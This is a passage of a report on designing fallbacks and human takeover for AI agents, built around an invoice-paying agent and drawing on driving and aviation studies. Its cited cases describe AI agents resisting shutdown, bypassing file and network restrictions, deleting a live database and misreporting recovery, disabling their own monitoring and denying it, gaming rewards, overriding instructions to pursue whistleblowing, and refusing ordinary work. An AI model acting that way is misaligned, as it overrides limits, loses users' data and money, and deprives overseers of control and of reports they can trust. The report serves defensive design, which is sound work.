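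An agent can also carry out too many reversals. In another test, some machines in a scheduling task broke down permanently. When the researchers removed the limits on planning and on the amount of text the model could process, SagaLLM carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it abandoned the task. The researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original might behave differently. Still, it makes sense to limit reversals, for instance to one recall per order, as well as payments.

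Other designs let an agent go back and try a different approach. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its surroundings together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. Both should suit tasks such as programming in a closed test environment, where the software can restore everything the agent has changed. Restoring the environment would not reverse a payment, because a payment takes effect outside it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, and reversal of outside effects in even fewer.

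### Restarting after a halt

A careless restart can cause the harm that the halt prevented. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) measured what five agent frameworks do when a run continues after an interruption. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph repeated them after a crash but not after a pause for approval, so a developer who had tested only the pause would have missed the problem.

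Khan also tested what happens when several processes resume the same approved action at once. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried it out. Five processes could have sent 25,000 euros on one approval for a 5,000-euro payment. Khan's fix requires each process to claim the approval in a shared record before it acts, so that only one can proceed.

Before the invoice agent resumes, someone or something has to check that:

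- the cause is known, and the agent has passed a test of the fix
- the bank has given a final answer on every uncertain order
- the ledger matches the bank statement, including any payments people made by hand during the halt
- the supplier file, the approvals and the software versions are still valid
- only one copy of the agent can start

Software can do most of the comparing, but it can't always determine whether the cause is known. The agent should never authorise its own restart, because whatever misled it before the halt may still mislead it. Separate software could restart the agent automatically after a short bank outage that left no payments uncertain, much as the EU's rules let a driverless vehicle clear itself to resume. If any payment is uncertain, the clerk should check the bank's records and then decide whether to restart the agent.

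After a suspected break-in, or an attempt by the agent to get around a restriction, someone who isn't responsible for paying the suppliers on time should decide whether to restart the agent. A clerk taking calls from 40 unpaid suppliers has a strong incentive to believe that the problem is over.

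## Can a person take over in time?

Drivers usually take back the controls of an automated car within a few seconds, but they may need longer to understand what is happening around them. People who supervise AI agents often have more time, yet in a large experiment they approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A fallback that relies on a person therefore needs a plan for when that person answers wrongly or doesn't answer.

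### How long drivers need

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the car's request, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had little reason to hurry.

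The table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one condition and kept the others the same.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 seconds |
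| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers who have more time use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. In some studies, drivers who had little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

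Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety, because crashes come from the slowest responses. Real takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Suppose they average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5. On a log-normal curve, a typical curve with such a tail, about one driver in 370 would need more than ten seconds, compared with about one in 650,000 on a symmetrical bell curve. The one-in-370 figure also excludes drivers who never respond, as did the averages in some of the studies. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

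According to one earlier review that they cite, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another, ten seconds is adequate. The ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 therefore looks reasonable for most drivers who are awake, as long as the car can stop itself for the rest.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeovers go better when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when they have far too much. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The researchers propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in each situation and add a buffer, but they say the idea needs more research.

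### Hands on the wheel are not enough

Studies differ on when a takeover is complete. Some measure the time until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Others measure the time until the first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure. Drivers take about as long to put their hands back on the wheel in easy situations as in hard ones, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex, so the first measure is a poor guide to whether they have understood the problem.

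Even a deliberate input may be the wrong one. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator experiment on what predicts how quickly and how well drivers take over. Each of 57 drivers took over nine times on a motorway, seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task given to the drivers, and analysed 466 takeovers.

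Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster, especially in reflexive actions. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, defined as what the driver can handle minus what the situation demands. Part of this link may come from how it was measured, because drivers rated both their own capacity and performance in the same questionnaire after each takeover. A driver who felt the takeover had gone badly may have marked both down. But spare capacity also helped to predict how the car moved, which this bias can't fully explain.

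The same difference would matter for the accounts clerk who supervises the invoice agent. A clerk who has followed the batch all afternoon can respond quickly to a "pending" reply. But with three suppliers on the phone, the clerk may respond quickly by sending the payment again.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes how the autopilot switched itself off after ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The pilots took the controls, but the handover otherwise failed.

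| Seconds after the autopilot switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | One of two copilots takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 | The other copilot remarks that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 45 | The second copilot starts calling the captain, who is resting |
| 46 | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 97 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 50 metres per second |
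| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The pilot who was flying mostly kept the nose up. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, although it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Within a minute, before the captain reached the cockpit, the aircraft had left the conditions in which it could fly.

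The computers had registered a sudden drop in several speed readings, and one of their checks was designed to detect blocked probes. But the messages on the crew's display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust, without identifying the speed readings as the cause. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. Another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

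The stall warning was also misleading. The software discarded the readings that triggered it whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots (111 km/h), so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he reacted by pulling the nose up again.

Better messages might not have saved the flight. BEA also points to the pilots' shock and their lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. In earlier cases of lost airspeed, crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, but no aircraft had strayed far from its path, and the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control. Their safety model relied on a surprised crew first steadying the aircraft and then diagnosing the fault. This crew could do neither, and each failure made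 the other worse.

Most invoices can wait, so an agent that processes them rarely has to hand over to a clerk who has no time to read what went wrong. Its developers can still make the mistake of writing messages that describe only consequences, such as "Payment tool disabled, batch locked." A message that includes the cause, such as "the bank sent a reply that we have never tested," gives the clerk somewhere to start investigating.

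### Advising a vehicle or driving it

A driverless car has no one in the driver's seat, so any human help has to come over a radio link. SAE defines two kinds. In **remote assistance**, a person gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, and the car's system keeps driving. In **remote driving**, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* shows why an assisted car's automated driving system may be no help if the link to its remote operator fails. Suppose the car reaches roadworks that the system wasn't designed for and calls an operator, who guides it through. If the connection drops halfway, the system has to take over in those same conditions, so nobody can count on it to stop the car safely.

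The proposed rule would allow remote operation of either kind only where the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. A separate onboard system, built only for that manoeuvre, could perform it. The car in the example could then enter the roadworks only if this system could bring it to a suitable stop among cones and workers.

Braking in a straight line is a simpler alternative, but in earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, a remotely driven car that did this on a city street ran a high risk of being hit from behind. The manoeuvre is also unlikely to be low-risk in many situations according to the British guide BSI Flex 1886, which requires some self-driving ability on board for when the link fails. Germany's rules for remotely driven vehicles require a minimal risk manoeuvre but don't specify its design.

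The rule excludes remote help in some of the places where a car needs it most. The researchers accept this, with possible exceptions for rescues and disasters. They illustrate the idea with a worked example but haven't tested it on vehicles. The reasoning is still sound, because no manufacturer controls the phone network, and a safety argument that needs a perfect connection will eventually fail.

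A clerk can likewise advise the invoice agent, for instance by confirming that a supplier has changed banks, or can log in and make the payment. The same rule applies to both. Suppose the clerk is guiding the agent through an unfamiliar bank's payment form and is called away after the third of five steps. If the software can cancel the form or save it as a draft, the clerk's absence does no harm. If it can't, the agent shouldn't have started, and the clerk should make that payment by hand.

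### How people supervise agents

The best field data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which people interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

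According to Anthropic, experienced users stop checking every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. Most turns last under a minute, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% had grown to more than 45 minutes. Few people are likely to watch closely for that long.

Agents also stop by themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. These were the most common reasons for stopping on each side:

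| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
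| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In a wider sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents running on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are rough because a language model made all the classifications and Anthropic couldn't see what its customers' software did before or after a call.

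A person who is involved can still miss a problem. Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with people tiring of approving things.

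An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. But the testers' low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over the session, since they had equally little to lose throughout.

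Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This gap is a reason to ask for fewer and larger decisions, though it doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, since plans may simply be more debatable than commands. The invoice agent's clerk would probably pay more attention to one summary of forty payments, with the three unusual ones at the top, than to forty separate prompts.

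Claude Code returns to manual approval when its automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The hardest cases then go to a human reviewer, and reviewers in the experiment caught 13.6%. A reviewer who has seen few prompts that day and knows something is wrong may catch more, but the published figures don't cover this situation.

### What a handoff message must contain

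Approving a command takes one click, whereas a person who takes over half-finished work has to reconstruct what the agent did. The message should spare them most of that effort. It needs:

- what went wrong and the likely cause, with anything uncertain marked as such
- what the agent has finished, what it hasn't started and what is in doubt
- what the software is blocking now
- the one decision or action needed, and by when
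- anything the person must not do
- the access and records they will need
- what happens if nobody replies

For the invoice agent on its Friday afternoon, with invented details, the message could read:

> **The invoice batch stopped at 16:12, and one payment is uncertain. Please confirm by 16:30 that you are dealing with it.** The bank answered "pending" to order 19 (3,200 euros to Meyer Office Supplies), a reply we have never tested. The likely cause is today's change to the bank's interface, but nobody has confirmed that. **Please do not pay this invoice again yet**, because the money may already have gone out. Please phone the bank, quote order 19's reference from the attached list of all invoices, and record the answer in the ledger. Of the other invoices, 18 are paid and confirmed and 21 have not been sent. Two of the unsent invoices are due on Monday, and you can pay them by hand with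 your own bank login. The agent can't send any payments until you release the batch. If you haven't confirmed by 16:30, the software will phone your deputy.

Conventional code should fill in the numbers from the bank's replies and the payment log, because an agent that has lost track of its work would write a summary that reads well but is wrong. The language model can draft the explanation of the cause. The software should also send one message for the whole problem. If it sends one for every failed step, the clerk will have to work through them one by one, like the copilot who read out message after message while the aircraft climbed.

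Even with a good handover message, people need to practice taking over. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover, and the copilots of flight 447 had never trained for the takeover they faced. A clerk who processes one small batch of payments by hand each month will at least know where to log in when they have to take over.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed depends on how often agents ask and how long each answer takes:

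people kept busy = agents × requests per agent per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Suppose a company runs 40 agents that each raise one request an hour, and each request takes a person five minutes. That is 200 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 3.3 people busy. If a shared fault, such as a change at the bank, raises the rate to six requests an hour per agent, the company needs 20 people.

Four people aren't really enough even on a normal day. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait with four people on duty is about five minutes, according to a standard queueing formula (Erlang C). A fifth person would cut it to about one minute, because each person would then be free about a third of the time to take new requests.

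The shared fault leaves a backlog that lasts long after the fault ends. Four people can answer 48 requests an hour, so an hour with 240 requests leaves 192 unanswered. When the rate returns to 40, the team can clear only eight of these an hour, which takes another 24 hours. With five people, it takes nine hours. If each agent stops at its first unanswered request, the queue can't exceed 40, but then all the agents may end up standing still, much as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

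Few companies will pay 20 people to stand by in case many agents need help at once. It is cheaper to have the software group requests that share a cause, so that someone phones the bank once and the answer goes to every affected agent. The grouping has to be right, though, because a wrong answer would also go to all of them. Staff should handle the remaining requests in order of how soon waiting will cause harm. An invoice due today comes before one due next week, even if it arrived later.

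### When nobody answers

The software should never treat silence as approval. If it did, the agent would have the most freedom at night and on holidays, when a mistake would go unnoticed for longest. The company can set a timetable instead, as the driving rules do. For the invoice agent it might look like this:

| Time | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 16:12 | Holds all orders, saves the status of order 19 and messages the clerk |
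| 16:30 | Phones the deputy if the clerk hasn't confirmed |
| 16:45 | Phones the finance manager, and warns that two invoices are due on Monday |
| 17:00 | Locks the batch and withdraws the agent's access to payments, but keeps checking order 19 |
| Monday, 9:00 | Sends everyone an updated message and keeps the batch locked |

Only a reply from a person should stop the calls. A delivered e-mail or an automatic out-of-office reply doesn't show that anyone has taken charge. Meanwhile, the agent can keep working in drafts mode.

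For some tasks, waiting does more harm than a likely mistake would. The company should decide in advance what the agent may do in those cases, and write it down as a limit that software can enforce. For instance, it could let the agent pay electricity bills of up to 500 euros through a second, tested bank if they fall due while nobody is available. If the agent has to invent such an exception itself, it will be choosing its own powers when its information is worst.

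An answer can also come too late. If the clerk approves Friday's batch on Monday morning, the deputy may already have paid the two urgent invoices by hand. Each request should therefore have an expiry time, as well as the usual checks before a restart.

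## Will an agent stop when it should, and who should decide?

Agents often keep going when they should stop, so a company shouldn't leave the decision to the model alone. The model also detects problems that outside software misses, so it makes sense to let either one stop the work. Someone or something other than the model should decide whether to restart it.

### What agents do when they are unsure or blocked

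When instructions are unclear, the safest response is usually to ask. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested agents on real programming problems with details removed, and gave them a simulated user who could supply those details. Asking improved the agents' results by up to 74% compared with guessing, but most agents guessed unless instructed to ask. They also had trouble telling a vague request from a complete one.

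Training a model to reason step by step doesn't seem to fix this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that can't be answered, for instance because information is missing. It found that this training made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer. The models are old by now, and the questions didn't involve tools.

Agents also work around limits. *Door's Locked, Try the Window* gave three leading coding agents a task that required editing a file they were only allowed to read. The agents often bypassed the restriction instead of stopping. A user who asks for the edit may want the file unlocked, so not every case is a clear violation. But companies use such permissions as hard limits, which don't work if an agent lifts them whenever a task seems to require it.

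Clearly instructing a model to allow shutdown makes it much less likely to resist, but doesn't fully prevent resistance. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish warned models partway through a set of maths problems that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100.

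A model can also refuse a task and then carry it out. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, from July 2026, calls this "safety drift". The researchers gave seven models, all old by then, tools to read and write files and run code. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun".

| | Used a tool anyway | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused in words** | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 |
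| **Did not refuse in words** | None | Mistral 7B |

In one run, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the database several times, and then tried to run code that would remove the record. The researchers saw similar sequences in several models. Their scoring was strict and counted any tool call as a failure, even one that only read a file. Each model attempted the task only once under these conditions, so "four out of seven" isn't a rate to expect elsewhere.

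Their explanation, which is probably right, is that a refusal is only text, so the software around the model kept prompting it for the next step, for up to ten turns. The same loop can keep an agent running after it has finished its task. When Llama 3.1 was given the harmless task of calculating an average profit, it kept repeating the same tool call.

The proposed remedy is a separate software layer that compares each tool call with what the agent has already said and ends the run if they conflict. In a replay of the recorded failures, the layer flagged every unsafe call before it took effect. This is weak evidence because the layer reused code written to score the same runs. Developers can get much of the benefit more simply by giving the model a "stop" tool. If the invoice agent calls this tool because an order may be a duplicate, the software holds the order, and nothing the model writes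 later can release it.

### Failures to stop in real use

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. It deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company started to separate test databases from live ones.

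Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. In some, Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites or reached data behind an access check or a fee. Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

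Anthropic found "minimal real-world impact", but this was partly luck. In July, researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip did no harm because it was marked as spam. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This second measure works whatever the model does.

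Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier, more serious incidents. Testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The models then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found that they tended to disregard or misinterpret the evidence they had that the internet was real, and that they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

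Anthropic has since changed how it wants testers to word such limits. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises "You should not access the internet" in place of "You do not have internet access". This is good advice for any agent, because an instruction still applies when an assumption turns out to be false. For example, "Never pay an account number that differs from the last correct payment" still protects the company if the supplier file is damaged, whereas "The supplier file is correct" gives the model a reason to ignore the damage.

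An OpenAI research model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the project it was working on asked for results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published there. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that earlier models had given up at this point. They seem to have stopped because they couldn't get any further. Testing whether an agent stops when blocked may therefore measure its skill, and a company would have to repeat the test with every stronger model.

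In October 2026, ABC News reported two more cases at OpenAI in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this could be harmless over-persistence but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

Such behaviour is a small share of what agents do. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* (hugobowne) reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions. Rates are far higher in experiments because every run includes an obstacle, while most ordinary work has none. But if an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each counts as one completion, a rate of 0.01% would mean one circumvention a day.

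### Why training can discourage stopping

Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt many tasks and rewarding good results. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and stopping earns 0. The agent meets a task that it can't finish within the rules, but it can finish by breaking one. If the grader notices the violation with probability d and then subtracts c points, breaking the rule earns on average

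(1 − d) × 1 − d × c

This is positive unless c is greater than (1 − d)/d. If the grader detects one violation in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the reward for success. If the grader checks only the result, d is 0 and no penalty is large enough. An invoice agent that earned points for every invoice marked as paid would score highest by resending "pending" orders until the bank returned "accepted".

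Anthropic has some direct evidence that training tasks contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour when they allow cheating or can't be completed without it. When it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged problems in over 10% of the environments, the simulated settings where models practise. Some allowed cheating and others were broken.

To test the effect, the company trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model then attacked systems outside its test environment and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring in order to cheat on a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is fairly strong evidence that the training caused the behavior, although no ordinary training run contains such a high concentration of bad tasks.

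Scientific American reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Removing impossible tasks therefore won't be enough to keep agents within their instructions.

Developers can instead score agents so that stopping is the better choice when they are unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a marking scheme for factual questions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. Answering then raises the model's average score only if its chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model with a 75% chance of being right gains nothing on average by answering.

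OpenAI's figures from 2025 suggest that a model can avoid many wrong answers by abstaining, while losing few right ones. On a set of hard factual questions, its model GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time, was wrong 26% of the time and was right 22% of the time. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the time, was wrong 75% of the time and was right 24% of the time. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding abstention.

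Agents are likely to lose more good work by stopping, because people give them tasks that they can often do. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of finishing each task properly. If it is trained to stop when that chance is below 75%, it will stop at all of these tasks, and seven in ten of those stops will be needless. If the threshold is 50%, it will attempt them all and get three in ten wrong. The better threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a single one can't suit both payments and draft e-mails.

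Models can also learn to look cautious. During training, Anthropic's Mythos Preview gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company noticed this along with other signs of cheating and went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier. An agent rewarded for asking questions could similarly learn to ask about everything.

Users already complain about needless refusals. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026), developers object that the agent blocks even work that a client has commissioned. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed some recent complaints to overcaution. We can't tell from complaints how common the problem is, but they do explain why a company with paying customers can't simply train its agents to stop whenever they are in doubt.

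### The case for an outside trigger

An outside control can stop an agent whether or not the model would stop on its own. DIGIT reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns companies not to rely solely on models' built-in safeguards, which attackers may bypass and which may be too weak where the risks are high. The centre also recommends an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

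Anthropic reached a similar view after its incidents. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has added a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to break out of a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The drawback is that outside software usually has less information about the task than the agent does. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which uses the term in a different sense, describes an agent that reads an internal document and then sends an e-mail. Each step looks safe alone, but together they may leak passwords if the document contained any. After the GitHub incident, OpenAI paused access to its model and built monitoring that follows whole runs, according to *OpenAI Pauses Advanced AI Model After Repeated Security Evasions*. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed earlier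 failures. The new system caught significantly more of them and missed only minor ones, Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports. Replaying known failures is a sensible minimum, but it gives little information about whether the system would catch new ones.

Monitoring also has to cover the relevant runs. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 records but missed a batch in which models also had internet access. That batch contained one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million records found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

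### The case for letting the model stop itself

The model reads everything that passes through the task, including details that no rule covers. Suppose an invoice is for office chairs, and a note in the same file says the company sent the chairs back. The payment software would not block the payment, because the amount, the account number and the approval are all in order, but the model may well notice the note.

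Both leading American developers have written guidance on when an agent should pause or stop. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, accepts that waiting for a person takes a lot of time in long tasks. It asks Claude to keep working in the meantime where it can, and to prefer choices that someone can reverse. It says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. If Claude is blocked, it may report that it can't do the task, which Anthropic considers much better than getting around a safeguard. The constitution also prefers that Claude raise concerns at the start of a task rather than stop partway through, because half-finished work can cause harm.

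OpenAI's Model Spec serves the same purpose for its models. The 2025 edition requires a model to work within a scope agreed with the user, which covers acceptable side effects and when to pause for approval. The scope must also include a timer, or an equivalent, that ends the work unless the user extends it. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document to rely more on the model's judgement in situations its instructions don't cover.

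The timer is the most useful of these ideas for an agent outside its tested conditions, because the work ends by default and the model doesn't have to recognise that anything is wrong. Ordinary software should run the timer rather than the model, because guidance describes what developers aim for in training, and agents still went past restrictions in the summer of 2026, long after both companies had published their guidance.

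A rule can also get lost during the work. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift" and discusses it in groups of agents that pass tasks to each other. The invoice agent might hand half its batch to a second agent with the message "pay these twenty" and leave out "stop if the bank's reply is unfamiliar". The paper offers a framework for finding such losses but does not measure how often they happen. It advises against relying only on repeating safety-critical rules in the prompt.

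A model may also be too persistent in raising an alarm. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude believed that Anthropic was about to launch a model that had failed a safety test. A fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive reviewed the evidence and told Claude to drop the matter, but Claude carried on and coached an employee in whistleblowing. Some readers will think Claude was right, but the case gives companies a reason to separate an agent's power to stop work from its power to campaign. The invoice agent should be able to stop its own work and send one message to a fixed contact, and the software should block it from pursuing the matter through other channels.

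### Either may stop the work, but only an outsider may restart it

The two triggers can be combined. The model has its stop tool, the outside software has its own rules, and either one starts the same fallback, which conventional code carries out. The model can't cancel a stop, including one that it started itself. Only a person can, or separate software with access to independent evidence. Here is how this might work for the invoice agent:

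| What happens | Outside software | The model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank replies "pending" | Stops the batch | Wants to send the order again | No double payment |
| The company has returned the goods | Finds nothing wrong | Stops | The clerk checks the invoice |
| The model changes its mind about that stop | Keeps the order blocked | Asks to continue | The clerk still checks |
| Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to stop | Finds nothing wrong | Stops | A needless halt |
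| A known supplier bills for goods that never arrived | Finds nothing wrong | Finds nothing wrong | The company loses the money |

The design does well on the first three rows. In the fourth, an outsider can use the model's trigger to disrupt the company's payments, though a delay is usually a smaller loss than a theft. No arrangement of triggers helps with the last row, because neither the agent nor the software has the evidence.

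Having two triggers reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. Suppose the software misses 30% of failures and the model misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 12%. But if the software raises a false alarm on 1% of good actions and the model on 2%, together they raise one on almost 3%. At 10,000 good actions a day, that is about 300 false alarms, compared with 100 from the software alone.

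The 12% is probably too optimistic as well. Engineers in the chemical industry stack layers of protection in the same way, and they count a layer as independent only if it would still work when the others fail. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, people refused only six of the 116 that the automated check missed. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16. The mistakes of a model and a monitor built on the same model may overlap even more.

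The main weakness is that the system now depends on whoever is allowed to cancel a stop. A clerk who receives 300 false alarms a day will soon cancel every alarm by reflex, including the real ones. If nobody is on duty overnight, every stop lasts until morning. Separate software can reduce the workload by cancelling routine stops after a factual check, for instance once the bank has confirmed an uncertain payment.

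The clerk also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, and one of OpenAI's agents denied what it had done. A clerk who reads only the agent's explanation leaves the decision partly with the agent, regardless of who is allowed to cancel. This is another reason for the software to take the facts in its message from the bank's records. For the same reason, the agent must have no access to the monitor's settings or to the list of people the monitor alerts.

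Later training can undo the design too. If the developers treat every cancelled stop as a mistake, the next version of the model will learn to stop less often, even when uncertainty is justified. They should judge a stop by the information the model had available at the time. When a reply has never come up in testing, stopping is correct even if the payment turns out to be fine.

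## How can a fallback be tested, and what do laws and standards require?

A company can test a fallback by deliberately breaking the agent's assumptions in an environment where mistakes do no harm. In several such tests published by research groups in 2026, agents often carried on too long or reported false results. The EU AI Act, Singapore's framework for agents and guidance from the American standards agency NIST all deal with stopping an AI system, but none specifies such a test.

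### Breaking one assumption at a time

Engineers call this method fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use. For the invoice agent, testers would build a simulated bank that moves no money and replies "pending" on demand.

Testers should first break one assumption at a time, so that they know which fault caused the result. They also need normal runs for comparison, because an agent that halts at everything would pass every test that contains a fault. They can then test combinations of faults. According to Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) found that agents designed to reflect on their mistakes held up worse than simpler ones under combined stress.

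Five measurements cover most of what a company needs to know:

- the share of faults that the system detects, and how many actions the agent takes first
- the time from the fault to a safe state
- the harm done by then, such as wrong or repeated payments
- the share of normal runs that end in a needless fallback
- the share of halted runs that restart correctly after testers repair the fault

If a run never reaches a safe state, it has no time to include in the average, so the average makes the fallback look faster than it is. Testers should publish the number of these runs next to the average. They should also count payments using the simulated bank's records, since the agent's own log may be wrong.

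The table is a possible first set of tests for the invoice agent, with invented limits.

| Assumption | What the testers do | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
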